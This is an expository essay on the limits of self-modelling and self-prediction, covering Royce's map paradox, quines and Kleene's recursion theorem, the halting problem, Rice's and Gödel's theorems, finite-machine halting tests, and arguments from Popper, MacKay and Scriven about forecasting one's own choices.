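# Can a system fully model itself? The limits of self-simulation and the role of an outside reference in self-repair

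## What a complete self-model would have to contain

A self-model is a part of a system whose state represents the whole system, completely or partly. A simple example is an operating system's list of running programs. Logicians began to work out how far such self-representation can go in the 1930s, and engineers and physicists later ran into the same question. The question matters in practice because a machine that monitors and repairs itself has to work from some representation of itself. If every such representation has gaps, it may leave out the part that contains a fault. The same concern now applies to AI systems that check their own work.

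### A map of England in England

The standard picture of the difficulty comes from the American philosopher Josiah Royce (1899), in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. Royce imagined someone who levels a patch of English ground and draws a perfect map of England on it. In a perfect map, each detail of the country has one detail of the map to represent it, and different details have different representatives. Because the map is now part of the surface of England, it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on without end. If the series stopped at a last map, with no further map inside it, the original map would not be perfect.

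Royce did not take this as proof that a perfect self-model contradicts itself. He borrowed the German mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection as one whose members can be paired one to one with the members of a proper part of it (a part short of the whole). The whole numbers fit this definition because each can be paired with its double, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, which uses only the even numbers. Bertrand Russell used the same example in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919) to show that the map only seems paradoxical. The even numbers are a map of the whole numbers, the multiples of 4 are a map of that map, and the multiples of 8 are the next map, with no contradiction at any step.

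So the regress shows that if an exact, detail-for-detail map occupies only part of its territory, it must have infinitely many details. A computer's memory has finitely many, so it can't hold such a map of itself in only part of it. A simpler argument also shows this, since ten things can't be paired one to one with seven of them.

Royce himself pointed out that the conclusion depends on its conditions. If a single mark may stand for many details, the map need not contain itself. A road atlas on a table in Leeds, for example, contains no picture of itself. Alternatively, the representation may use the whole system instead of just a part. In a row of four elements *abcd*, *b* can represent *a*, *c* can represent *b*, *d* can represent *c*, and *a* can represent *d*. This representation is exact and finite, but it leaves no separate component to serve as the model.

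Another solution, which matters more for computers, is to use a description instead of a map. A description doesn't need a separate mark for each thing it represents. The short sentence "Draw within England an exact map of England" specifies the entire endless series of maps within maps.

### States, programs and computations

In a machine made of ten switches, each switch is either on or off, so it holds one bit. The machine's full state is whatever distinguishes its condition at one moment from any other, here the setting of all ten switches. Each switch doubles the number of possible settings, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

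A program is a finite text that determines what the machine does next, given its present state. If this machine is a counter, its program reads the ten bits as a binary number, adds one, and returns to zero after 1,023. A computation is the sequence of states that follows from a starting state, interpreted as representing something, in this case counting. An ordinary computer keeps its program in memory, so the program's text is part of the state, along with the data it works on.

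The phrase "understood as standing for something" is needed because a physical device and an abstract computation are separate things, connected by representation. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument, using "representation" in the sense in which a physicist lets a wavefunction stand for an electron. The paper also gives a minimal test for a good representation. One can run the device and then represent the result, or represent the starting state and work out the result abstractly, and the two answers should agree closely enough for the purpose at hand. A self-model has to pass the same test, but the abstract calculation happens inside the device.

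Horsman and colleagues add that one object can have several good representations. A physicist may treat a rubidium atom as a two-level quantum bit or as a system with many orbitals. A self-model can therefore be complete only at a particular level of detail. A perfect record of the ten bits would omit the temperature of the switches and the dust on their contacts, though the dust may eventually matter.

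### Five senses of modelling oneself

Much confusion about self-models comes from using one phrase for tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest task is for a system to store a description of how it is built, such as source code or a blueprint. This description can take up a small part of a large machine, because a rule like the counter's takes one line whether the counter has ten bits or ten million. Some programs print their own text. Svozil (2016) proves in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that any deterministic system capable of universal computation (able, given enough time and memory, to run any program) can contain a complete description of itself.

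*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with distinguishing a "passive" description, which an outside agent supplies, from an "active" one, which the system obtains by examining itself. A finite system can contain a passive description of itself, but in general it cannot obtain an active one, because examining a machine can change its state and no procedure recovers the underlying rule from behaviour in every case. For example, someone who has watched a counter go from 0 to 900 cannot rule out that it resets at 901.

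Representing one's full state requires far more, because the state includes the contents of memory, and those contents include the self-model. Royce's map applies here. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the slogan "An agent can't fit inside its own head." It argues that modelling the world in every detail includes modelling oneself in every detail, which takes a model as big as oneself. It also allows that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, and be unable only to work out most of the consequences. These claims are compatible because a short description can determine every later state without listing any of them. The slogan would be false if it were a claim about such descriptions.

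A system that has a description of itself can use it for self-simulation, which means computing its own successive states, or a later state. Calude and colleagues hold that a passive description makes this possible. The difficulty depends on what "itself" means. Running a fresh copy on some other input is routine, and engineers often run one operating system inside another. Reproducing the present run is harder, because the present run includes the simulation. The simulated machine must at some point start simulating too, which creates the same nesting as a map that contains a map of itself.

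To predict itself, a system must also work out its future state or action before it occurs. Calude and colleagues show that no universal computer can always do this. For any output the computer can produce, some program produces it in the least possible time. Since a universal computer can imitate any predictor, a predictor that always finished before its target would let the computer beat its own minimum time, which is impossible. Svozil therefore warns against confusing determinism with predictability. Speed is not the only obstacle. MIRI researchers give the example of someone mapping the route of an unfinished road when the construction crew will see the map and build the road to disprove it, however quickly the map is made.

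Finally, a system may try to verify that it works correctly. None of the other abilities is enough for this, because a machine can hold a flawless blueprint of itself while one of its parts has burnt out, and a perfect record of ten bits doesn't show whether those bits are correct. Verification can also require much less than the other abilities. For example, a clerk can check a sum fairly well by adding the column from the top and then from the bottom, without a model of his own brain.

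### Counting what a part can represent

A part of a machine has too few settings to represent every state of the whole. If seven of the ten switches serve as the self-model, they have 2⁷ = 128 settings, while the whole machine has 1,024 states. That leaves, on average, eight states of the whole for each setting of the self-model. The missing information is in the other three switches, which have eight settings among them, and the self-model looks the same under all eight. For a machine of *n* bits with a self-model of *k* bits, the number of states per setting is 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A thousand-bit machine that uses half its memory for a self-model has 2⁵⁰⁰ states for each setting, a number with 151 digits.

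In physics, *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by noting that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system.

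A self-model that leaves out part of the system's present state can't always predict its future exactly. Suppose the self-model consists of the counter's seven leading digits. These change at the next step only if the last three digits are 111, which is one case in eight, and the leading digits don't show whether that is the case. They therefore don't determine even their own next values. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that two underlying states with the same encoding in a self-model can develop differently, which rules out an exact forecast. The self-model can still support less precise forecasts. For example, the leading digits will change exactly once in the next eight steps, whatever the last three are, and knowing this is enough for many purposes.

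The count is correct only if the machine can be in any of its 1,024 states, and many machines can't reach all of their states. For example, three bits have eight possible settings, but if the bits are always equal, only 000 and 111 ever occur, and reading one bit tells you all three. File compression uses the same kind of regularity. It works because the files people keep are a tiny and orderly fraction of all possible files.

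A designer can arrange this on purpose by making three of the seven bits in the self-model copy the three switches outside it at every step. Between steps, the machine then occupies only 128 of its 1,024 states, and the seven bits determine its whole state exactly. This is a complete self-model inside a proper part of a finite machine. There is no regress, because anyone who reads the seven bits already knows that part of the state, so the model doesn't need a second copy of them. But the machine can no longer use the other seven-eighths of its states between steps.

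If a stray charge flips the middle one of the three equal bits, 000 becomes 010. Anyone who reads only one bit will then get the state wrong, concluding 000 from the first bit or 111 from the middle one. Inferring all three bits from one works only while the machine is in a permitted state, 000 or 111, and this fault takes it out of those states. Reading all three bits exposes the disagreement, and a majority vote gives 000, but that vote would be wrong if the machine had started at 111 and two bits had flipped.

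The copying machine does no better. If one of its outside switches flips, the self-model is wrong until the next copying. The self-model is then accurate again, but it contains the damaged value and nothing marks that value as damaged, because an up-to-date record of the machine's state does not include what that state should be.

### References, and the question about repair

A thermostat has both a reading and a reference. Suppose its sensor reads 17 degrees and its dial is set to 20. The reading alone is neither right nor wrong, but comparing it with the dial setting gives an error of three degrees, which switches on the heating. The dial setting is the reference, meaning the standard we compare a system's condition against to tell whether, and where, it is wrong.

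How well a thermostat set to 20 degrees corrects errors depends on which part fails. If a window blows open, the sensor reading drops below the dial setting and the heating comes on. If the dial slips to 25, the thermostat heats the room to 25 degrees and registers no error, because the fault has changed the standard itself. If the sensor reads three degrees low, the room settles at 23 while the reading matches the dial. Further comparison between the sensor and the dial cannot reveal either fault. A second thermometer would expose the bad sensor, and a note of the intended temperature would expose the slipped dial.

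Each of those is an external reference, meaning one that the fault under repair cannot also have altered. Whether a reference is external depends on the particular fault and has little to do with location. A note taped inside the thermostat's casing can be used to correct a slipped dial, but a second sensor across the room is no help if it left the factory with the same miscalibration as the thermostat.

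The counting argument therefore does not by itself rule out self-repair. Replacing a burnt-out part takes a description of the part and a test that finds it, and a system can have both without representing its full state. Repair does need a reference that has survived the fault, so the question is which faults leave such a reference inside the system and which require correction to start from outside. When self-repair fails, an outside repairer can help if the repair is impossible only from within, and perhaps if it requires more resources than the system has, but not if it is impossible for every system.

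## Programs that describe themselves, and questions they cannot settle (1931–1965)

A machine that repairs itself needs a description of its own design. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program for any job can be written so that it also works out such a description, its own complete text. In the same decade, logicians proved that no general method can settle certain questions about what programs do. These results are closely related, because a program that has its own text can apply any fixed prediction method to that text and then do something other than what the method predicts.

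### Two lines that print themselves

The simplest case is a program that prints exactly its own text, without any input and without opening the file that contains it. Such a program cannot simply put its whole text between quotation marks and print it. In the programming language Python, the command `print("hello")` prints the word hello. If the quotation marks had to contain the whole program, they would also have to contain the word `print`, the brackets and the quotation marks themselves. As with Royce's map of England, the copy would have to include itself and more, so the quoted text would have to be longer than itself.

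The solution is to store the text of only part of the program and use it twice. Suppose the name `s` stands for some stored text, and consider this line:

```
print("s =", repr(s)); print(s)
```

The first command prints the characters `s =` and then the stored text inside quotation marks, which Python's `repr` adds. The second command prints the stored text again without quotation marks. Now let the stored text be this very line, and put it above:

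```
s = 'print("s =", repr(s)); print(s)'
print("s =", repr(s)); print(s)
```

When this program runs, its first command prints the upper line and its second prints the lower line, so the output matches the program character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *The Recursion Theorem*, Minea (2019) gives the general recipe as a table that describes part of the program, plus code that prints both the table and the rest of the program. There is no regress because the program can rebuild its upper line from `s` by adding a few characters, so it doesn't need a stored copy of that line.

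The example also shows that a program's stored text can serve as an external reference for repairing the rest of the program, but not for repairing the stored text itself. Suppose an error puts an extra space between the two commands in the lower line. Python ignores the space, so the program still runs. It prints the lower line from the stored text, without the extra space, so replacing the damaged program with its output would repair it. But if the extra space gets into the stored text instead, the program prints it in both lines, and the error spreads to the lower line.

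### Kleene's recursion theorem

Kleene's theorem implies that a program can do any computation on its own text, not just print it. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states that for any program A that takes a program text and some data *w* as inputs, there is a program R that, given only *w*, does what A would do with R's own text and *w*. For example, if A prints the program text it receives, R prints its own text. If A instead checks whether that text matches *w*, R accepts its own text and rejects everything else.

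The proof constructs R with the help of another program, F. Given the text of any program M, F writes out the text of a new program with these instructions: "Run M on M's own text and let *r* be the result. Then run A on *r* and *w*." F doesn't run the new program, so F always finishes. If we give F its own text, it writes out a program we call R, with these instructions: "Run F on F's own text and let *r* be the result. Then run A on *r* and *w*." Running F on its own text produces the text of R, so *r* is the text of R, and R then runs A on its own text and *w*.

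As Fenner points out, R computes its description during the first part of its run instead of starting with it in memory. He also notes that the theorem holds for every general-purpose programming language, including C, Java and Python.

Kleene stated and proved the result in two lines of a short paper about notation for ordinal numbers (numbers that extend counting beyond the finite). *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) reports that when students once asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he replied, perhaps as a joke, that he had just "fiddled around" with one of the standard assumptions.

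The theorem lets a program obtain its own text, but not its full state, which also includes working data that change as the program runs. A program that takes no outside input could use its text to recompute any earlier state of its run, given enough spare memory. But the counting argument above still applies to any copy of its present state.

Fenner also suggests that the theorem refutes an early objection to artificial intelligence, that humans are self-aware and machines aren't. That seems right only if self-awareness means access to one's own text, which is much less than people usually mean by it.

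### Whether a program halts

Having its own text does not guarantee that a program can work out everything it will do. The best-known obstacle is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no single program answers it correctly in every case.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof. Suppose a program H takes any program and any input, and always correctly returns yes if the program halts on that input and no if it runs forever. We can then use H to write another program, *q*, which takes the text of a program *p* as input and runs H to check whether *p* halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, *q* loops forever. If H returns no, *q* halts at once.

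When *q* runs on its own text, it loops forever if H returns yes, meaning that *q* halts. If H returns no, *q* halts. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case that does the opposite of whatever a supposedly complete method predicts.

With the recursion theorem the proof is even shorter. A program obtains its own text, runs H on it and does the opposite.

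H fails in the same way even if it runs on a separate computer, provided that it follows a fixed program that can be copied into *q*. So this limit applies to every system that works by a fixed program. But *q* defeats the H it contains, and another test may be right about *q* and fail on a different program.

Most textbooks credit the halting theorem to Alan Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu found that his 1936 paper does not contain the halting problem or the word "halt". Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that no program can always determine whether another program will ever print a given symbol, and that question is easy to convert into the halting problem and back.

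The main proof in Turing (1936), *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, has more to do with self-simulation. Turing's machines are supposed to print the binary digits of a number forever, and he called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits. He supposed that there was a test for this and described a machine that applies it to each whole number in turn, treating the number as the code of a machine. It copies the first digit printed by the first circle-free machine it finds, the second digit printed by the next one, and so on.

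Each stage of this work finishes, so the copying machine is itself circle-free, and at some point it reaches its own number. If it is the fiftieth circle-free machine on the list, it must work out the fiftieth digit of its own output, which is the digit it is trying to print. When it simulates itself to find that digit, the simulated machine reaches the same point and has to start its own simulation. The digit never appears, so the machine isn't circle-free, which is a contradiction, and the test can't exist. Turing knew a quicker proof that reverses each digit, but he worried that it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

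### Rice's theorem and its scope

In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that covers a very large class of questions about programs besides whether they halt. Yanofsky's version, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003), is that every nontrivial property of computable functions is undecidable. The function a program computes pairs each input with its output, or with no output if the program never finishes on that input. A property is nontrivial if some computable functions have it and others don't.

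The recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose there is a test for such a property. Let *a* be a program whose function has the property and *b* a program whose function lacks it. Now take a program that obtains its own text and runs the test on it. If the result is yes, it then behaves exactly like *b*, and if the result is no, exactly like *a*, so the test is wrong about this program either way.

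Rice's theorem applies to "sorts every list correctly" because that is a property of the function a program computes. It does not cover "has fewer than a thousand characters", which is a property of the program's text that one can check by counting. "Finishes within 100 steps on input 7" is also outside the theorem, because a fast program and a slow one may compute the same function. One can check this property by running the program for 100 steps.

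Some questions outside Rice's theorem are also hard. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is the shortest one that does its job, because the answer depends on the program's text. Fenner proves that no program can produce an infinite list containing only shortest programs. If one could, we could write a program R that searches the list for a program longer than R and then behaves like it. R would do the same job with a shorter text, so the listed program wouldn't be the shortest. Therefore, no general method can reduce every program to its minimum size.

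For self-checking, the important question is whether a program computes what its specification requires. If some programs do and others don't, this is a nontrivial property of the function the program computes, and Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right yes or no for every program. The theorem still allows a verifier that never approves an incorrect program but sometimes rejects a correct one or returns "don't know", and such a verifier can be useful.

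### A system's proof of its own consistency

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had already found a similar limit for mathematical proof in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that are precise enough for a program to check whether a text is a valid proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

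A program that Fenner uses to prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows why. The theorem states that such a system leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The program, R, searches through all possible proofs in the system, one after another, for a proof of the statement "R runs forever", and stops if it finds one.

Suppose the system proves that R runs forever. Then R eventually finds the proof and stops. The system can also prove that R stops, by listing the finitely many steps of R's run. The two results contradict each other, so the system is inconsistent. Therefore, if the system is consistent, there is no such proof and R runs forever.

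To get from here to the second theorem, notice that the argument in the last paragraph uses only facts about programs and proofs, and a system with enough arithmetic can express all of them. So the system can prove that *if* it is consistent, R runs forever. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would have a proof that R runs forever, and we have just seen that this makes it inconsistent. (Löb's theorem, a close relative, concerns what a system can conclude from the fact that it proves a statement.)

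Even without this limit, someone who doubted a system would learn nothing from its proof of its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. A proof in an outside system can be more informative, as when standard set theory proves that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. That proof helps only someone who already trusts set theory, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

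### The diagonal pattern

All these arguments have the same structure, which Yanofsky presents in a form adapted from the mathematician F. William Lawvere. To see it at work on halting, imagine a table with a row for every program, showing whether it halts when given the text of each program as input. A corner of it might look like this:

| | given *p*₁ | given *p*₂ | given *p*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
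| *p*₁ | halts | runs on | halts |
| *p*₂ | runs on | runs on | halts |
| *p*₃ | halts | halts | halts |

The diagonal entries, from the top left, are *halts, runs on, halts*. Reversing each one gives *runs on, halts, runs on*. This new row differs from the row of *p*₁ in the first column, from the row of *p*₂ in the second, and so on. It therefore differs from every row in the full table, so no program behaves this way. But if the halting test H existed, anyone could use it to write a program that did, so H doesn't exist.

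In general, let *f*(*t*, *u*) be the value in column *t* of row *u*, and let α be a rule that changes every possible value, as "reverse it" does for yes and no. Define a new row by *g*(*t*) = α(*f*(*t*, *t*)). If *g* were row *u* of the table, then *f*(*u*, *u*) = *g*(*u*) = α(*f*(*u*, *u*)), so α would leave *f*(*u*, *u*) unchanged. Since α changes every value, *g* cannot be in the table. Svozil uses this scheme to argue that a system with at least two possible properties cannot express all of its properties from within.

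Yanofsky also runs the argument in the other direction. If the new row *is* in the table, then α must leave some value unchanged, and that value is called a fixed point. The logician Hartley Rogers's version of the recursion theorem is an example. For every computable rule that turns program texts into program texts, some program does the same thing before and after the change. The rule "add one to whatever the program outputs", for instance, changes any program that outputs a number but makes no difference to one that runs forever without output. So the pattern of argument that rules out a halting test also proves that a program can have its own text.

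Self-reference may not be essential here. Yanofsky points out that the changed entries needn't lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has at least one. Banning programs from reading their own text would not make a halting test possible in any case, since the recursion theorem lets a program compute its text without reading it.

### One program at a time

These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they still allow proofs about what many particular programs will do. The two-line program above halts, because it only stores a text and prints twice. A loop that subtracts one from a positive whole number until it reaches zero also halts, whatever the number. Programmers can also choose a restricted language in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. All programs in such a language halt, but some computable functions cannot be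 written in it.

Whether one program halts on one input is never undecidable in the technical sense. Either the program that always prints "yes" or the program that always prints "no" gives the correct answer, though we may not know which. A particular formal system can still be unable to prove whether a given program halts, as with Fenner's R, but a stronger system may be able to prove it.

Turing made this distinction in 1936. He considered the sequence whose *n*th digit is 1 if *n* encodes a circle-free machine and 0 if it doesn't. No machine can print the whole sequence. Yet he thought that, as far as anyone then knew, it might be possible to calculate any given number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, an essentially new method would be necessary to get more.

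Proof can therefore still be worth attempting for a system that checks itself, even though halting is undecidable. An engineer who wants a guarantee about one controller needs a proof about only that controller, and can choose a design that makes the proof easier. The theorems matter more for a system that must judge any program it is given, including programs written to fool it.

### Machines with finite memory

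The halting theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a repeating loop is easy to recognise once it happens, so the hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating. They describe a program that searches for twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually search forever without finding another. It never returns to an earlier state, because the numbers it tests keep growing.

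A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't keep entering new states forever. If it has *n* bits in all, it has 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose it is deterministic, so each state leads to exactly one next state, and it receives no further input. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop forever, so a run that halts can't visit any state twice. Such a run includes at most 2ⁿ states, counting the starting state, and takes at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. A machine that is still running after that many steps will never halt.

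This gives a complete halting test for *n*-bit machines. A separate machine holds a copy of the first machine's state and an *n*-bit counter, which counts up to 2ⁿ − 1. It runs the copy one step at a time, adding one to the counter at each step. If the copy halts, the answer is yes, and if the counter reaches its maximum first, the answer is no. The separate machine needs about 2*n* bits, plus a little for its own instructions.

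The original machine can't use this method on itself, because the copy alone would fill its memory and leave no room for the counter. Adding *n* more bits doesn't help, since the copy must then include those bits as well. A larger machine outside it can therefore settle a question that the original has no room to settle by this method.

Even for tiny machines, the test can take impractically long. With *n* = 300, enough memory for about 37 characters of ordinary text, a machine has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion billion steps a second, the test could take 2 × 10⁷² seconds, or about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Using a physical bound on the time and energy that a computation needs, Calude and colleagues judge any computation of more than 10³⁰ steps infeasible.

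Many machines halt or repeat much sooner than this worst case. But a machine with 2³⁰⁰ states, where the state that follows each one is chosen at random, still takes about 2 × 10⁴⁵ steps on average before it first repeats, which is far too many to run. The halting problem is therefore solvable in principle for finite machines, but the method that works for all of them is impractical.

### No general shortcut

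In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which bears on whether a cleverer test could avoid running the program step by step. It shows that some computations need a lot of time. For any time limit that grows with the length of the input and that a program can itself calculate efficiently, there are yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle within a somewhat longer limit but not within the original one. In their version the longer limit had to grow faster than the square of the shorter one. A year later Frederick Hennie and Stearns reduced the gap to a logarithmic factor.

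A diagonal argument with a time limit shows that no program can always predict whether a program halts within *T* steps in half that time. We can always find out by running the program for *T* steps. Suppose a program B could answer every such question correctly in at most *T*/2 steps on the same computer. For a very large *T*, we can write a program *q* that obtains its own text, runs B to find out whether *q* halts within *T* steps, and then does the opposite. It loops forever if B returns yes and stops at once if B returns no, so B is wrong in both cases.

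If B returns no, *q* has used at most *T*/2 steps to run B and a small number to obtain its own text, so it halts within *T* steps and B is wrong. If B returns yes, *q* never halts, and B is wrong again. The same reasoning works if B takes 99 percent of *T*, provided *T* is large enough. So no method that is right about every program can be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program.

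This argument also concerns the worst case. It excludes a shortcut that works for all programs, but some programs do allow shortcuts. If the ten-bit counter starts at zero, its reading after *T* steps is the remainder when *T* is divided by 1,024. Anyone can therefore work out, without running it, that it reads zero after 10³⁰ steps, because 1,024 divides 10³⁰ exactly.

It also depends on B and *q* running at the same speed. If a second computer takes a thousand steps in the time the first takes one, it can run a copy of *q* and have the answer long before *q* reaches its limit. The program *q* can include B's instructions, but it can only run them at the speed of its own computer.

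## Whether a deterministic machine can predict its own next move (1950–1970, with later replies)

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle in a deterministic world and could calculate the whole future from them. Laplace's intelligence stood outside the world it calculated. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine inside the world could not fully predict its own future states, even if classical physics governed all its parts.

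Popper gave several arguments. One, which is close to Royce's map, is that a machine can't keep a full and current description of itself, because writing the description is one of the activities it has to describe. Another uses Gödel's theorem. Popper argued that if someone will later ask the machine whether the information it then holds is consistent, the machine can't work out in advance whether it will be able to answer. But an engineer could build it to return an error message to all such questions, and that reply is easy to predict. The first argument is stronger, and the counting argument supports it for finite machines. But the first argument concerns the machine's full state, so a machine might still be able to predict something much smaller, such as the next digit it will print.

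### A machine that does the opposite

Suppose a machine has two parts. The first forecasts whether the machine's next output will be 0 or 1 and stores the forecast in a memory cell. The second reads the cell and prints the other digit, so the stored forecast is always wrong. Giving the first part more data or speed doesn't help, and neither does reversing the forecast before storing it, because the second part reverses whatever digit is in the cell.

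If *P* is the stored forecast and *A* is the output, the wiring makes *A* = 1 − *P*, while a correct forecast requires *A* = *P*. Both equations hold only if *P* is ½, which the cell can't store. The problem arises because the forecast is an input to the machine whose output it predicts, so changing the forecast also changes the output. Astronomers who forecast Jupiter's position don't face this problem, because their calculations have no noticeable effect on Jupiter.

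An observer can predict this machine's output. Suppose the first part stores 0 whenever it can't find a forecast that would come true. Anyone who knows this can predict that the machine will print 1. The machine could also record that prediction in a second cell that the output part doesn't read. So it can hold a correct forecast of its own output, but only in a cell that doesn't control that output.

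Takács argues that the paradox makes determinism "internally self-contradictory". The contrary machine is evidence against this because it is fully deterministic and anyone could build one. The contradiction arises only if we also require the digit in the first cell to be correct.

Most ways of responding to a forecast still allow a correct one. A machine that reads a 0 or a 1 as its forecast and then prints a 0 or a 1 can follow only four rules: always print 0, always print 1, copy the forecast or reverse it. One forecast is correct under each of the first two rules, and both are correct under the copying rule. Only the reversing rule makes both false.

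### Telling people what they will choose

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to people in 1960. Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of Anna's brain and works out that she will choose porridge for breakfast instead of prunes. He may well be right if he keeps quiet, but if he tells her and she believes him, her brain is no longer in the state he based the forecast on. MacKay concluded that she would make no mistake by refusing to believe the forecast, because her belief would change the facts on which it rests. A sneeze is different, since it may come whether or not anyone has told her about it.

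This seems right about what Anna has reason to believe, but it doesn't show that her choice was undetermined. The sentence "Nobody has told Anna a forecast of her breakfast" is true until someone tells her one. In the same way, the scientist's secret forecast can be true even though announcing it might have made it false.

MacKay also argued that the scientist couldn't correct the forecast by allowing for its effect on her, because he would then have to allow for the effect of that correction, and so on without end. But an endless series of corrections can still lead to a definite answer if the corrections get smaller quickly enough.

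### Forecasts that come true once announced

Economists had already argued in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon both used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to make this argument.

Suppose a pollster announces that a share *p* of voters will support a candidate, and the share who then do so is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Announcing 0.4 leads to a result of 0.5, announcing 0.5 leads to 0.55, and announcing 0.55 leads to 0.575. Each correction is half the size of the one before, and the series approaches 0.6. If the pollster announces 0.6, the result is also 0.6, and the forecast comes true. The pollster can find this fixed point directly by solving *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

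A fixed point always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Let *f*(*p*) be the result after a forecast *p*, with both between 0 and 1. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is then at least zero at *p* = 0 and at most zero at *p* = 1. Since the difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero for some *p*, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

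The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated correction will find the fixed point. If the response to a forecast *p* is 1 − *p*, only a forecast of 0.5 comes true, but correcting a forecast of 0.3 gives 0.7, and correcting 0.7 gives 0.3 again.

That response is the contrary machine's rule extended to the values between 0 and 1. An electorate can split evenly, but the machine can print only 0 or 1, so its response jumps from one to the other and the theorem doesn't apply. Changing the forecast to "a 1 has a 50 percent chance" doesn't help, because a deterministic machine that reads it will still print one particular digit.

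A crowd's response can also change abruptly. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes voters who desert a candidate as soon as a forecast shows her winning. Suppose she gets 55 percent of the vote if the forecast gives her half or less, but a tenth of the electorate deserts her if it gives her more, leaving her with 45 percent. Then no forecast can be right about her share of the vote, or even about who wins. If only 3 percent of the electorate deserts her, a forecast of 52 percent comes true.

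Scriven also pointed out that Simon's forecaster needs two facts that the voters lack: how they would vote without a forecast and how a forecast changes their votes. A rich opponent could pay for polls to learn both and then upset the result. Votes also come in whole numbers, so the result never responds to the forecast in a perfectly continuous way. But if adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast is wrong by at most one vote.

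Later work reached conclusions that at first seem to conflict. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a market economy under uncertainty and found that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, presented in 2025, proves that accurate forecasts are always possible and efficient to compute, however much they influence events.

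The difference lies partly in what counts as accurate. The 2025 proof draws on a standard called outcome indistinguishability, which requires that no test in a chosen set detect a mismatch between forecasts and events. Suppose a forecaster tells a contrary machine that the chance of a 1 is 49 percent, then 51 percent, and keeps alternating. The machine prints 1 after each 49 percent forecast and 0 after each 51 percent forecast. Half the outcomes are 1 and every forecast is close to one half, so a test too coarse to separate 49 from 51 percent detects no error. But taken at face value, these forecasts give almost no help with guessing the next digit.

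### Scriven's claim and the race to calculate

Anna has to hear a forecast before she can defy it, but Scriven argued that some choosers are unpredictable even if nobody tells them the forecast. His chooser is rational, has at least two options, and values defying the predictor more than any difference between the options. The chooser also has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it before choosing.

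Suppose this information correctly implies that the chooser will take the left-hand path. The chooser works this out, realises that the predictor will expect it, and goes right. The forecast is then false, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false forecast or none. Even complete knowledge of the chooser would imply no forecast, because true statements can't imply a false one. He distinguished this from ordinary secrecy: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." The chooser could also be a computer, since a programmer can easily give it the motive.

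Scriven proposed an experiment in which a predictor announces whether a person will turn his head left or right, and the person does the opposite. This was his answer to critics who might object that a person we knew completely would have to do as predicted. Even a guess has a one-in-two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. If the person defies ten guesses, the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024.

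Scriven's proof infers too quickly that because the predictor can't work out the choice, the predictor's information doesn't imply it. If the chooser is deterministic, a complete description of the situation together with the laws of nature implies the choice. But when the predictor deduces the choice, that is another physical event, and the chooser may respond to it. Someone else, whose information the chooser doesn't have, could still predict the choice. Scriven accepted that the chooser can't defeat every predictor. If the only options are left and right, and one predictor announces left while another announces right, one of them must be correct.

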